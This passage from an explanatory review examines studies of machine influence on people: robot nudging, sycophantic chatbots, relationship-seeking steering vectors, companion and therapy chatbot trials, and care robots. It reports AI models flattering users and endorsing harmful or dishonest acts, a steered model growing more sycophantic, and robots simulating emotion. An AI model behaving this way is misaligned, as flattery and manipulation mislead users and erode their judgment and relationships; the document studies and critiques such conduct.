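| Buying an electric car | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.19 |
| Using tote bags | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Using an electric scooter | 0.004 | 0.07 | 0.0005 |

Kalashnikova and colleagues count four significant results for the human and two for each device, and conclude that the human influenced people on more questions. This count is sensitive to small differences in p-values. For tote bags, the three speakers have almost the same p-value, but only the results for the human and the smart speaker count as significant. With seven habits and three speakers, there were 21 tests, and about one would come out significant by chance even if nobody had changed their mind. A standard correction for this lowers the significance threshold to about 0.0024, which leaves the robot and the smart speaker with one significant result each and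 the human with none.

This doesn't mean that the machines were more persuasive. P-values depend on group size as well as effect size, and the groups here were unequal. To claim a difference between the speakers, the researchers needed to test them against one another, which they did not do. The comparison also seems to pool people whom the speaker encouraged with people whom it discouraged, so opposite shifts could cancel out. The study also had no control group that simply gave its ratings twice. Some people may have answered differently because they were talking aloud instead of filling in a form. The paper's examples suggest that the wording changed too, from willingness to buy imported green beans in the survey to willingness to buy French ones in the conversation, and beans produced some of the strongest results.

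*Corpus Design for Studying Linguistic Nudges in Human-Computer Spoken Interactions* (Kalashnikova, Pajak and colleagues, 2022), an earlier report on the first 49 adults, suggested that a machine could influence people as much as a human could. That still looks like the safest reading of the adult data.

Annotators labelled the emotions they heard in the recordings. People whose ratings later changed had sounded less confident in the opening minutes than people whose ratings did not change. With 17 emotion labels and five stages of conversation, some differences like this would appear by chance. If this one holds up, an affective computing system that detects hesitation could be used to pick out which people to pressure.

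### Whether age explains the difference

The French experiments are poor evidence that children give in to machines and adults don't, because the tasks and the recruitment differed as well as the ages. The children played a game that the team describes as a test of social preferences, which usually means choosing how much to share, and they may have had no settled view about that. The adults rated habits, such as taking the train, that many of them had probably already formed opinions about. The children all came from one private school, while the adults had chosen to attend a study about ecology and machines, and more than half were over 45.

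The two groups may also have seen the human partner differently. Schoolchildren hear suggestions from adults all day, so a talking robot has the advantage of novelty. Adults find it more natural to talk with a researcher than with a robot, and the research team suspects that people felt freer to reconsider their opinions with a human.

The experiment with the lines is better evidence because both age groups did the same task with the same robots. But their instructions differed, and nobody compared the two groups directly. Age probably does matter, because children are generally more open to social influence, but these studies cannot show how much. A convincing test would give children, teenagers and adults the same task and instructions, include a human partner for every age group, and compare the groups directly.

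### What agreement does to trust

The robots in these experiments tried to change people's minds, whereas a sycophantic chatbot tells people they were right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Science*) reports experiments on how this affects people.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models, all now old, approved of what a user had done. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven open-weight models. On general requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time and the models far more often. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of the harmful or dishonest actions in another set, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature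 onto a document.

The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This looks like the average of three gaps in percentage points (48, 51 and 47), which is a much bigger difference than a 49% relative increase. The human score on the Reddit posts was zero because the researchers selected posts where the human verdict did not affirm the user.

In July 2026 *Science* published a letter from Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, which Simanaitis (2026) quotes at length in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*. Meng objected that highly rated comments from strangers may not reflect how people talk in real life, where they flatter too. A friend would probably be gentler than a Reddit commenter. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the researchers say that no single human baseline is perfect because people use one AI system as an adviser, an editor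 and a source of neutral opinion at once. They chose strangers with no stake in the quarrel because many users expect neutrality. That choice is reasonable as long as readers don't take the figure as a comparison with friends.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States tested how approval affects the person who receives it. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that was instructed to treat their behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

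| | Imagined conflicts | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right (seven-point scale) | 1.5 to 2.0 points higher | 1.0 point higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends (seven-point scale) | 1.0 to 1.5 points lower | 0.5 points lower |

The figures compare people who got approval with people who got disapproval. Effects were smaller for real conflicts, presumably because people know more about their own quarrels and have firmer views on them. In the imagined conflicts, participants also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. These messages are stronger evidence than ratings, although nobody had to send them.

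Participants also trusted the approving model more. The researchers measured the two kinds of trust separately with a questionnaire. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains that "performance trust" covers whether a system is capable, dependable, consistent and meticulous, while "moral trust" covers qualities such as honesty, integrity and goodwill. Approval raised performance trust by 6 to 8% and moral trust by 6 to 9%. It also made people 13% more willing to return with similar questions.

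These increases are small, but they have little to do with merit. In the live experiment, the same model wrote both sets of replies, and its instructions determined the verdict before the participant typed anything. Neither version deserved trust as an impartial judge, yet people judged the one that agreed with them to be more capable and better intentioned.

The main weakness is that the study compared a flattering chatbot with a disapproving one rather than a fair one, so some of the gap may come from people becoming less sure of themselves, or less trusting, after being criticised. Cheng and colleagues say that they had no neutral group because participants often took neutral replies as approval. In the imagined conflicts, a crowd had judged the person to be in the wrong. In the live experiment, nobody knew who was right, and some of the people the model reassured may have deserved it.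 The experiment shows that people move towards a chatbot's verdict, which is harmful only when the verdict is wrong, as the tests of the models suggest it often is.

A warm tone mattered less than agreement. When one experiment presented the same verdicts in either a friendly, human-like style or a neutral one, the style made no significant difference to how right people felt or whether they would apologise, and it had only a modest influence on moral trust. Removing a chatbot's endearments would therefore solve very little if it still flattered users. Warmth can still do harm indirectly, because training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic.

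### Labelling a reply as AI

An obvious safeguard is to tell people that a machine wrote the words. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) report in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written replies did. However, recipients felt less heard when they learned that a reply came from AI. This partly supports Sparrow's claim that the comfort people take from a machine rests on a belief about what lies behind it, though good wording clearly provides some of that comfort.

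Cheng and colleagues tested how labelling a reply as human or AI affects its influence. They told 801 people that a reply came either from another person or from an AI system, although AI had generated all the replies. People who thought a human had written the reply gave it higher ratings for quality and trust. The gap was about 1.1 points for moral trust and 0.6 for performance trust, on a scale from 0 to 7. People therefore marked the supposed AI down more for its character than for its performance, as calibrated trust would require if machines have no goodwill.

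The lower trust did not protect participants. Approving replies made them feel more justified and less inclined to make amends, and the label did not significantly change either effect. An experiment of this size should have detected a large protective effect but could have missed a small one. As before, confidence and action differed, and a disclosure notice may teach people to say that they distrust a chatbot while it continues to influence them.

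Beliefs about the adviser's objectivity did seem to matter. Participants who considered it more objective were more strongly affected by its approval, but the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so other differences between people could explain the link. Participants who had talked to the flattering model called it "fair" or "objective" about as often as those who had talked to the critical one. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford University (2026) that users are aware that models flatter them. They may know this about chatbots in general but not notice it in their own conversation. A warning that the system tends to take the user's side might therefore be a more useful label, but none of these experiments tested one.

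### One session with a scripted machine

The robots in these studies could barely hold a conversation. Snap, Crackle and Pop could only announce an answer and look around. The Paris devices could not respond to participants' questions, and people grew irritated with the smart speaker. A voice assistant built on a current language model could answer an objection, remember what the person said about their grandchildren and try another argument. Adults' apparent resistance to robots in 2018 is weak evidence about how they would respond to such an assistant.

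Scripts also rule out co-adaptation, since the machine says the same lines to everyone. And a single session mixes the effect of the machine with the effect of its novelty. The Paris participants were at first more interested in the robot than in the human, but had started to lose interest by the time it began its nudges, all within about a quarter of an hour. Over a month, a child might learn that the robots are often wrong and stop listening, or might become fond of them and listen more.

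Small samples are especially a problem when studying vulnerable users. Cheng and colleagues suggest that almost anyone can be susceptible to sycophancy, because the effects held across the personality traits and demographic groups they measured. Their participants were adults who do online surveys for a few dollars, and the live experiment kept to fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing them. Presumably few were in the middle of a breakdown. If one user in a thousand reacted dangerously to a flattering chatbot, an experiment with 800 people would have about a 45% chance of including no such person. If it did include one, that person's reaction would barely change the average.

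## Randomised trials of chatbot use over several weeks

Surveys cannot easily show whether chatbots make people lonely, because lonely people may seek them out. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a 12-month survey in which loneliness and chatbot use each seemed to lead to the other. Dunigan Folk, who worked on the survey, warned 404 Media against calling this a "spiral", because other changes in people's lives could explain both. A divorce, for example, might make someone lonelier and give them more time to use a chatbot.

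Random assignment deals with this problem because it should put roughly equal numbers of recently divorced people in the chatbot group and the comparison group. A large difference between the groups at the end is then probably due to the chatbot. But this reasoning applies only to comparisons between the assigned groups. Participants still decide how long to talk beyond the required minimum, so a link between longer use and loneliness within a trial is as hard to interpret as in a survey.

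### Setting the dose of relationship-seeking

The largest of these trials, reported by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested how a chatbot that tries to form a bond with people affects them. Of the 3,534 British adults recruited, 2,028 signed up to talk to a model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and the other 1,506 had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Hannah Rose Kirk also led the paper on socioaffective alignment, and the trial is directly relevant to its claim about changing preferences.

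The researchers needed a way to make a chatbot more or less relationship-seeking by a set amount. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which changes them, before it picks the next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add to the model's own at one of these layers. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on nearly 16,000 examples, each of which paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. If h is the model's list and v is the vector, the steered model carries on with

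h + λv,

where λ is the dose. Suppose that one of the numbers in h is 0.30 and the matching number in v is 0.10. A dose of 1 changes the 0.30 to 0.40, a dose of 0.5 changes it to 0.35, and a dose of −1 changes it to 0.20. The same thing happens to thousands of other numbers at once.

Each participant got one of five doses, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm, with claims of feelings and personal experiences). The researchers steered the model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, rather than giving it written instructions, which could have produced similar personas but are easier for users to override. When simulated users made requests such as "act more like a tool", models with written personas moved by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while a strongly steered model moved by less than 0.25.

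The vector also made the model more sycophantic, raising its average score on sycophancy tests from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. The trial used a narrower range of doses, but participants with a relationship-seeking model almost certainly had a more flattering one as well, and the flattery may explain some of the effects.

### Appeal, attachment and wellbeing

After each conversation, participants rated the model on scales from 0 to 100. On average, they found the relationship-seeking models (doses above zero) 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones (doses below zero), but no more helpful.

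The dose-response curve rose from the cold end, peaked at a moderate dose of 0.5 and fell at 1. Attachment and interest in future AI companionship also peaked at 0.5. Kirk and colleagues compare the fall to the uncanny valley, since people may dislike a machine that claims to be too human. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and estimated that the median 2025 model was equivalent to a dose of 0.28. Ordinary chatbots were therefore already fairly close to the most appealing level, although the exact position of the peak is uncertain because only five doses were tested.

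In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Slightly more than half of this change came from ratings of the relationship-avoiding models, which rose by 0.19 points per session. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points in a month. This small decline is what one would expect if users' expectations rise to match the warmth they receive. It still matters for developers, because ratings collected after a single conversation will exaggerate how much people continue to enjoy a warm persona.

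Over the same month, people became sadder about the conversations ending. Kirk and colleagues call this "separation distress" and measured it each week by agreement with one statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Separation distress averaged 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models. It rose by about 1.9 points per week across all the models, and faster at higher doses. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model for good, so the figures do not show attachment growing steadily. People also felt less understood by the model as the weeks went on, especially at higher doses.

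At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye, which took extra time for no extra pay. Of these participants, 44% accepted. Their odds of accepting were about twice those of people who had used the model only once, although participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies. On average, people were about as likely to say goodbye to a relationship-avoiding model as to a relationship-seeking one.

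Relationship-seeking models did not measurably improve emotional or social health compared with relationship-avoiding models. The researchers combined standard questionnaires into one score for emotional health (mainly depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) and another for social health (loneliness and social connections). The difference between the two groups was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small average effects in either direction. Relationship-seeking models did improve people's mood straight after a conversation, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this effect shrank over the month.

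This null result compares a warm chatbot with a cold one. It cannot show whether either is better or worse than having no chatbot.

### Emotional topics and memory

Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned half the participants to talk about emotional and personal matters and the other half to debate UK policy. The table gives the average effects of warmth and topic, in points on 100-point scales.

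| Outcome | Relationship-seeking rather than avoiding | Emotional rather than political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in disclosing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |
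| Seeing the AI as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |

Persona had more effect than topic on how people saw the AI, but less on how much they relied on it. Part of the topic's effect on reliance may come from the questions, which covered whether people had acted on the AI's advice or wished to discuss problems with it between sessions. People who had debated tax policy all week would have had little advice to act on. But the gap in reliance between the two topics also grew, from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Removing endearments from a general chatbot would therefore probably not prevent reliance among people who use it to talk through their troubles.

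After a month, people who had discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, the politics group had improved and the emotional group had not changed. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations deprived people of a possible benefit but did not directly harm them. This is tentative because it again compares two studies to which people were not randomly assigned. The paper gives the politics group's improvement as 0.09 standard deviations with an interval from 0.08 to 0.25, so one of those numbers is probably a misprint.

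Memory made little difference. Half of the participants had a model that received summaries of their earlier conversations, and they rated its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without memory. Memory had no significant effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful the model seemed, or on participants' health. It made the model seem slightly more like a friend (3 points) and AI in general seem slightly more conscious (4.5 points). Among people whose model had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking one still thought it remembered more, so warmth alone may create some impression of memory. On this evidence, restricting memory looks like a weak safeguard against attachment. But a month of short chats gives a system little to remember, and a companion that can recall the anniversary of a bereavement might have a stronger effect.

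### Liking, wanting and dependence

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "liking" an experience, the pleasure it gives, from "wanting" it, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but in addiction wanting can outlast liking, as when a gambler feels driven to play a machine that is no longer much fun. Kirk and colleagues argue that relationship-seeking AI produces a mild version of this pattern, since its appeal declined while users' separation distress rose.

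Kirk and colleagues also checked whether individuals came to want the model more while liking it less. They measured liking by ratings of how likeable and engaging the model was, and wanting by separation distress. Over the month, both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the model more but wanted it less. The remaining 23% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependency may be forming. They estimate that one more person will show this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The estimate rises to one more for every 11 people using a relationship-seeking model for emotional conversations rather than a relationship-avoiding one for politics.

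Calling this pattern dependency is premature. Feeling sad that something has ended, as people do after a good holiday, is different from feeling driven to do it. The classification also depends only on whether each person's ratings rose or fell, so someone whose enjoyment dipped slightly counts the same as someone who came to dislike the model. The reported odds imply that about a fifth of the people with relationship-avoiding models showed the pattern too, which makes it a poor marker of dependence on simulated affection.

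Better evidence would come from whether people keep chatting when nobody is paying them to. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either talking to the companion app Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Four weeks after the study ended, 22% of the Replika group who answered a follow-up survey (14 of 65) said they had continued, compared with 62% of the word-game group. Word games are a demanding comparison, since publishers design them to be played daily. Still, if three weeks with a companion commonly produced a compulsion, more of the Replika group would presumably have continued. Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week study of 149 people in which daily social and emotional conversations with chatbots increased attachment but not dependency.

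The trials therefore support claims of attachment but, so far, not of dependence in most users. Emotional dependence means reliance that is hard to give up and crowds out other sources of support, and Kirk and colleagues did not observe anyone trying to stop. They refer cautiously to "early signals" and note that severe dependence involves continuing despite harm.

Their result on future companionship matters more for the theory of co-adaptation. A month with a relationship-seeking model made people say they were more likely to seek AI companionship later, but a single session did not. Because people were randomly assigned to models, this is good evidence that using a system can change what people want from AI. However, the result concerns stated intentions, and the researchers did not report whether people acted on them.

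### The MIT and OpenAI trial

OpenAI worked with the MIT Media Lab on a four-week trial of ChatGPT. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use it for at least five minutes a day and collected more than 300,000 messages. Each person used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and had one kind of conversation: personal, impersonal or on any subject they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent socialising with people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

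The first version of the paper by Fang and colleagues, from March 2025, described differences between voice and text and between kinds of conversation. The revised version, from October 2025, reports no significant effect of either, so the trial does not show that a voice makes a chatbot safer or more dangerous.

People who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT did worse on all four outcomes. This is the trial's best-known finding, but it is only a correlation. The researchers assigned the voice and topic, while participants decided how long to use ChatGPT beyond the five-minute minimum. Someone having a bad month might well talk to it for longer. The associations were also small, as Guingrich and Graziano point out.

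On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely and socialising slightly less. These changes do not show an effect of ChatGPT, because every group used it. A change in the weather or the end of a university term could have caused both. To test whether ChatGPT made people less lonely, the researchers would have needed a comparison group that did something else instead.

### Chatbots compared with games and with other people

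Guingrich and Graziano compared Replika users with a group that played word games. After 21 days, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. With 155 people completing it, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, whereas Kirk and colleagues could rule out much smaller effects. The Replika group reported more desire for company and support than the word-game group after one and two weeks, but not after three.

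Guingrich and Graziano think the overall result hides differences between participants. People who began with a stronger desire for connection were more likely to attribute a mind and human qualities to Replika, and those who anthropomorphised it more reported larger effects on their relationships, usually good ones. They conclude that chatbots affect people's social lives through anthropomorphism. But participants were not randomly assigned to anthropomorphise Replika, so the link may arise because enthusiastic people rate everything about the chatbot highly, including its human qualities and its benefits. On a separate social health questionnaire that did not mention Replika, participants who anthropomorphised it more scored no differently from the rest.

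A harder test is to compare a chatbot with a person. Li's *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (2025) describes a preregistered trial with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year every day, chatted with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. According to the University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling did, although it left students in a less negative mood.

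Sam's messages contained more expressions of empathy than the human partners' messages. Ruo-Ning Li suggests that students texting Sam lacked the chance to give something back, since students responded in kind more often when texting a person. This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it, and a stranger on the same campus has other advantages, such as being able to meet for coffee or introduce the student to friends.

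De Freitas objects to the comparison because the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand. This is a fair point, since even a short meeting could make texting feel more like the start of a friendship. De Freitas also objects that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations, but this seems less serious now that Kirk and colleagues have found so little effect of memory.

De Freitas's own experiments found that talking to an AI companion relieved people's loneliness in the moment about as much as talking to a human stranger. When people used a companion every day for a week, each session brought relief, but the relief did not build up. That fits the results from Canada, where Sam improved students' mood without changing how lonely they were two weeks later.

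### Trials of therapeutic chatbots

Chatbots built for treatment have produced more encouraging results. *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition* reports that more than 70 specialists spent over 100,000 hours refining Therabot, a generative chatbot. *The Digital Mirror* describes a trial of Therabot with 210 patients and a month of treatment. Eating disorder symptoms fell more among people who used Therabot than among people on a waiting list, and the difference remained at eight weeks. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* notes that participants in the eating disorder group were at high risk but did not have an established disorder.

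Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues reported a larger trial in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (April 2026). They assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks with an AI platform called Kai, to face-to-face group therapy or to a waiting list. On a 21-point anxiety scale, the Kai group improved by 2.17 points more than the therapy group and 2.15 points more than the waiting list. It also improved more than the waiting list in depression, and more than both other groups in wellbeing. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups.

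Kai's advantage over group therapy is less impressive than it sounds, because it was almost the same as Kai's advantage over the waiting list. The therapy must therefore have helped with anxiety little more than waiting did. The waiting-list comparison is also weak, because people who know they are waiting for help may expect not to improve. Shoshani and colleagues also found that students who felt a stronger bond with Kai improved more, but students may have come to like Kai because they were getting better.

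Kai also differs from a companion such as Replika in ways that matter for safety. It provides mental health exercises, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*. A press release on EurekAlert! says that a human support team is available around the clock and receives an alert when the system detects acute distress. The trial therefore tested a chatbot with human support, and the benefits may not carry over to one without it.

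Reviews of the wider research disagree about whether chatbots reduce depression. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care* cites a pooled analysis in which chatbots reduced depression by 0.61 standard deviations, a moderate to large effect, but had little or no effect on anxiety and wellbeing. Huang (2026) reviewed chatbot treatments for depression and found no statistically significant effect overall. Emotionally responsive chatbots kept people using them for longer but were less consistently linked to recovery. This is a reason to be wary of companies that present time spent with a chatbot as evidence that it helps.

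Testing whether the therapeutic design matters requires comparing a therapy chatbot with a general one. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) did this in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, a pilot that assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessments alone. With about 60 people per group, the pilot was too small to detect a modest difference between the two chatbots.

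### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the comparison group. Therapeutic chatbots did better than waiting lists, and De Freitas describes a six-week study in which a wellness companion improved college students' wellbeing compared with not having the app. Companions reduced loneliness no more than journaling or word games did, and Sam reduced it less than a fellow student did. These findings are compatible, since a pleasant daily routine can help people without helping them as much as a friend would.

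Some participants also had more to gain than others. Kai's users all reported psychological distress at the start, while Kirk and colleagues recruited a cross-section of British adults, many of whom presumably felt fine. The Canadian students were at risk of loneliness but had thousands of potential friends around them. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on that trial, told UBC that companion chatbots could be more valuable to isolated people, such as some older adults, but none of these trials tested that.

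The companionship trials typically required 5 to 10 minutes of use a day, which is low by the standards of committed users. De Freitas cites interviews with Replika users whose sessions could last for hours. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) links sustained use over about a year with lower wellbeing, based on a survey that cannot establish the cause. A four-week trial of short chats cannot rule out the possibility that sustained use lowers wellbeing. A trial could assign people to two hours of use a day, but an ethics board would probably want evidence first that this was safe.

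The trials also protected participants in ways that ordinary use does not. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button for reporting harm, weekly debriefings and, at the end, advice about relationships with AI. Guingrich and Graziano asked people not to tell Replika anything sensitive, which ruled out much of what a troubled person would want to talk about. The 31 Replika users who scored worst on measures such as loneliness, self-esteem and mental health reported no greater effect on their relationships than the other 47. But a group of 31 is too small to reveal anything except a large difference, and all of them were well enough to complete three weeks of daily tasks and two interviews.

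## Field studies of companion robots and talking toys

Many people with dementia could not take part in the chatbot trials, which relied on participants to type messages and describe their own feelings. Researchers who test emotional robots in care homes therefore film the residents or ask staff how the residents have been. The robot they have studied most is Paro, a furry robotic seal. It weighs about as much as a newborn baby, moves its flippers and coos when someone strokes it. According to the review *Increasing efficiency and well-being*, it uses a basic model of emotions to display states such as happiness, anger and sleepiness.

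### Paro against the same seal switched off

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reported what was then the largest Paro trial, with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. The trial randomised whole homes so that residents in one group would not come across another group's seals. In nine homes, 138 residents each had a Paro to themselves for 15 minutes, three afternoons a week, for ten weeks. In ten others, 140 residents had a Paro with its robotic features disabled, making it a plush toy. The remaining 137 residents had their usual care. A research assistant introduced the seal with the same script each time and then left the resident to do as they liked with it.

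The switched-off seal looks and feels the same as the working one, so any advantage of the working seal should come from its movements, sounds and responses. The table gives the results after ten weeks, with the size of each significant difference in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Working Paro against switched-off Paro | Working Paro against usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | More (0.61) | Not applicable |
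| Talking to the seal | More (0.29) | Not applicable |
| Visible pleasure | No significant difference | More (0.20) |
| Agitation on video | No significant difference | Less (0.12) |
| Agitation rated by staff | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The robotic features held people's attention but did not clearly make them happier or calmer than a soft toy did. A small extra benefit is still possible, since the estimate for pleasure favoured the working robot. Moyle and colleagues conclude that a soft toy may be enough where money is short. The result weakens the argument that comfort justifies simulated emotion, because most of the comfort seems to be available without the simulation. Using a soft toy instead would not remove the illusion, though, as some people with dementia also take dolls for babies.

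The comparison with usual care is harder to interpret, because almost any pleasant interruption might have helped. Residents in the usual-care group had no new object and no one visiting to bring them one, and Moyle and colleagues note that participants otherwise spent much of their time sitting, wandering or asleep. The staff ratings are also weak evidence, because many care workers left the forms blank or incomplete.

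Novelty explains part of the benefit. In the first week, the working seal produced more pleasure than the switched-off one (by 0.59 standard deviations), but by the fifth week the difference was no longer significant. Five weeks after the sessions ended, Moyle and colleagues found little sign of a lasting effect.

In the first and fifth weeks, residents with the working Paro also showed more anger than those in usual care. In the videos, the anger seemed to come from a few people, who were angry because the seal had interrupted them, because other residents kept handling it or because someone took it away. Anger at losing the seal may be a sign of attachment, which the trial did not otherwise measure.

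### What the pooled trials add

Two reviews of robots in dementia care estimated similar reductions in agitation, and their disagreement is mostly about how certain that benefit is. Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia*, found that robots reduced anxiety and also reduced agitation, by 0.36 standard deviations, but had no significant effect on depression or quality of life. Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, estimated a reduction in agitation of 0.32 standard deviations, which was not significant. The reviews pooled partly different trials, and Kim and Jeon used a more cautious method for small numbers of studies, which gave a range from −0.07 to 0.71.

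Kim and Jeon reviewed 34 randomised trials with 2,476 people, including children. Only one of seven kinds of outcome, a broad group of psychiatric symptoms, improved significantly, and that result depended on five of its six trials. They conclude that the evidence does not yet support routine use of care robots.

Some residents may also benefit more than others, which the averages would not show. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes an analysis in which people with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more from Paro. The researchers who did the analysis recommended using Paro only for people with low to moderate agitation. If they are right, Paro is least likely to help the most distressed residents, who give a home its strongest reason to buy a robot.

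### Pepper in two retirement villages

Unlike Paro, the humanoid robot Pepper can sound happy or sad about what it is saying. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020) tested whether such displays deceive older people or make them grow attached to the robot. Fourteen residents of two retirement villages, aged 61 to 90, completed eight sessions over four weeks. In each session, Pepper spent five to eight minutes teaching them about the wonders of the ancient and modern world.

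When the content was happy, the emotive version of Pepper spoke faster and at a higher pitch, raised its chin and made larger gestures. It did the reverse when the content was sad. Ten people had four sessions with this version and four with a neutral one. The other four people met only the neutral version.

Van Maris and colleagues measured deception indirectly, reasoning that people might have been deceived if they rated the emotive robot as more intelligent or more of a social being. The group that met both the emotive and neutral versions of Pepper saw it as more of a social presence than the group that met only the neutral version (p = 0.046). But this was the only significant difference on 13 scales, so it could easily be chance, and people's ratings did not differ significantly between the two versions. A person can also find a robot sociable without believing that it feels anything.

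At the end, the researchers explained what they meant by emotional deception and asked whether Pepper had been deceptive. Three people said yes, but they all found the deception acceptable because the robot would otherwise have seemed too much like a machine. Most of the others said they had thought of it as a machine all along. One called it "a distraction for when you are lonely". A "yes" is hard to interpret here, since someone who can point out a misleading display has probably seen through it.

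Two of those three people were also the only participants who became highly attached to Pepper, which fits Scheutz's warning that attachment does not require a false belief. Of the others, seven had medium attachment and five had low attachment, and average attachment did not change significantly over time. The two highly attached people trusted Pepper more than those with low attachment (3.75 against 2.75 on a five-point scale), but two people are too few to support a general claim. The questionnaire, which the team adapted from one about consumer products, may also have missed some attachment, since two of the four people who said they would miss Pepper had scored low.

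Van Maris (2021), in *Ethical Implications of Artificial Expression of Emotion by Social Robots*, a doctoral thesis that also drew on surveys and laboratory experiments, concluded that deception and attachment may have occurred but had little impact on users. This finding is reassuring only for people similar to the participants. Thirteen of the 14 had a partner and said they were not lonely, and the team excluded two other people's data because they scored low on a cognitive test. The researchers also told participants how to arrange to see Pepper again, an option people do not have when a company discontinues their robot.

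### Older people's opinions and three kinds of deception

Larger surveys can reach people who would not volunteer to meet a robot. Berridge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults*, analysed answers from 825 American adults with an average age of 64. Respondents looked at pictures of two talking companion robots and said whether one would make them feel less lonely. They also said how comfortable they would be, if they had dementia, with their main carer letting them believe that an artificial companion was human.

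| | Under 65 | 65 and over | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would probably or definitely not feel less lonely | 58% | 76% | 69% |
| Somewhat or very uncomfortable with the deception | 64% | 73% | 69% |

Most of these respondents doubted that companion robots would comfort them. Ethicists often assume the comfort, as Sparrow does with his imagined grandparents, and ask whether it excuses the illusion. The respondents largely shared the ethicists' dislike of deception, but 31% would be comfortable with it, and a complete ban would override that group's wishes.

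The residents who met Pepper were less concerned about deception than the survey respondents, but they were judging a much milder form of it. A robot that raises its chin to look happy is still visibly a robot, whereas the survey asked about mistaking a machine for a person. The survey was also hypothetical, and about 95% of the respondents were white. Respondents without dementia were guessing how they would feel if they developed it. Dworkin and Dresser would disagree about how much that guess should count once the person has dementia.

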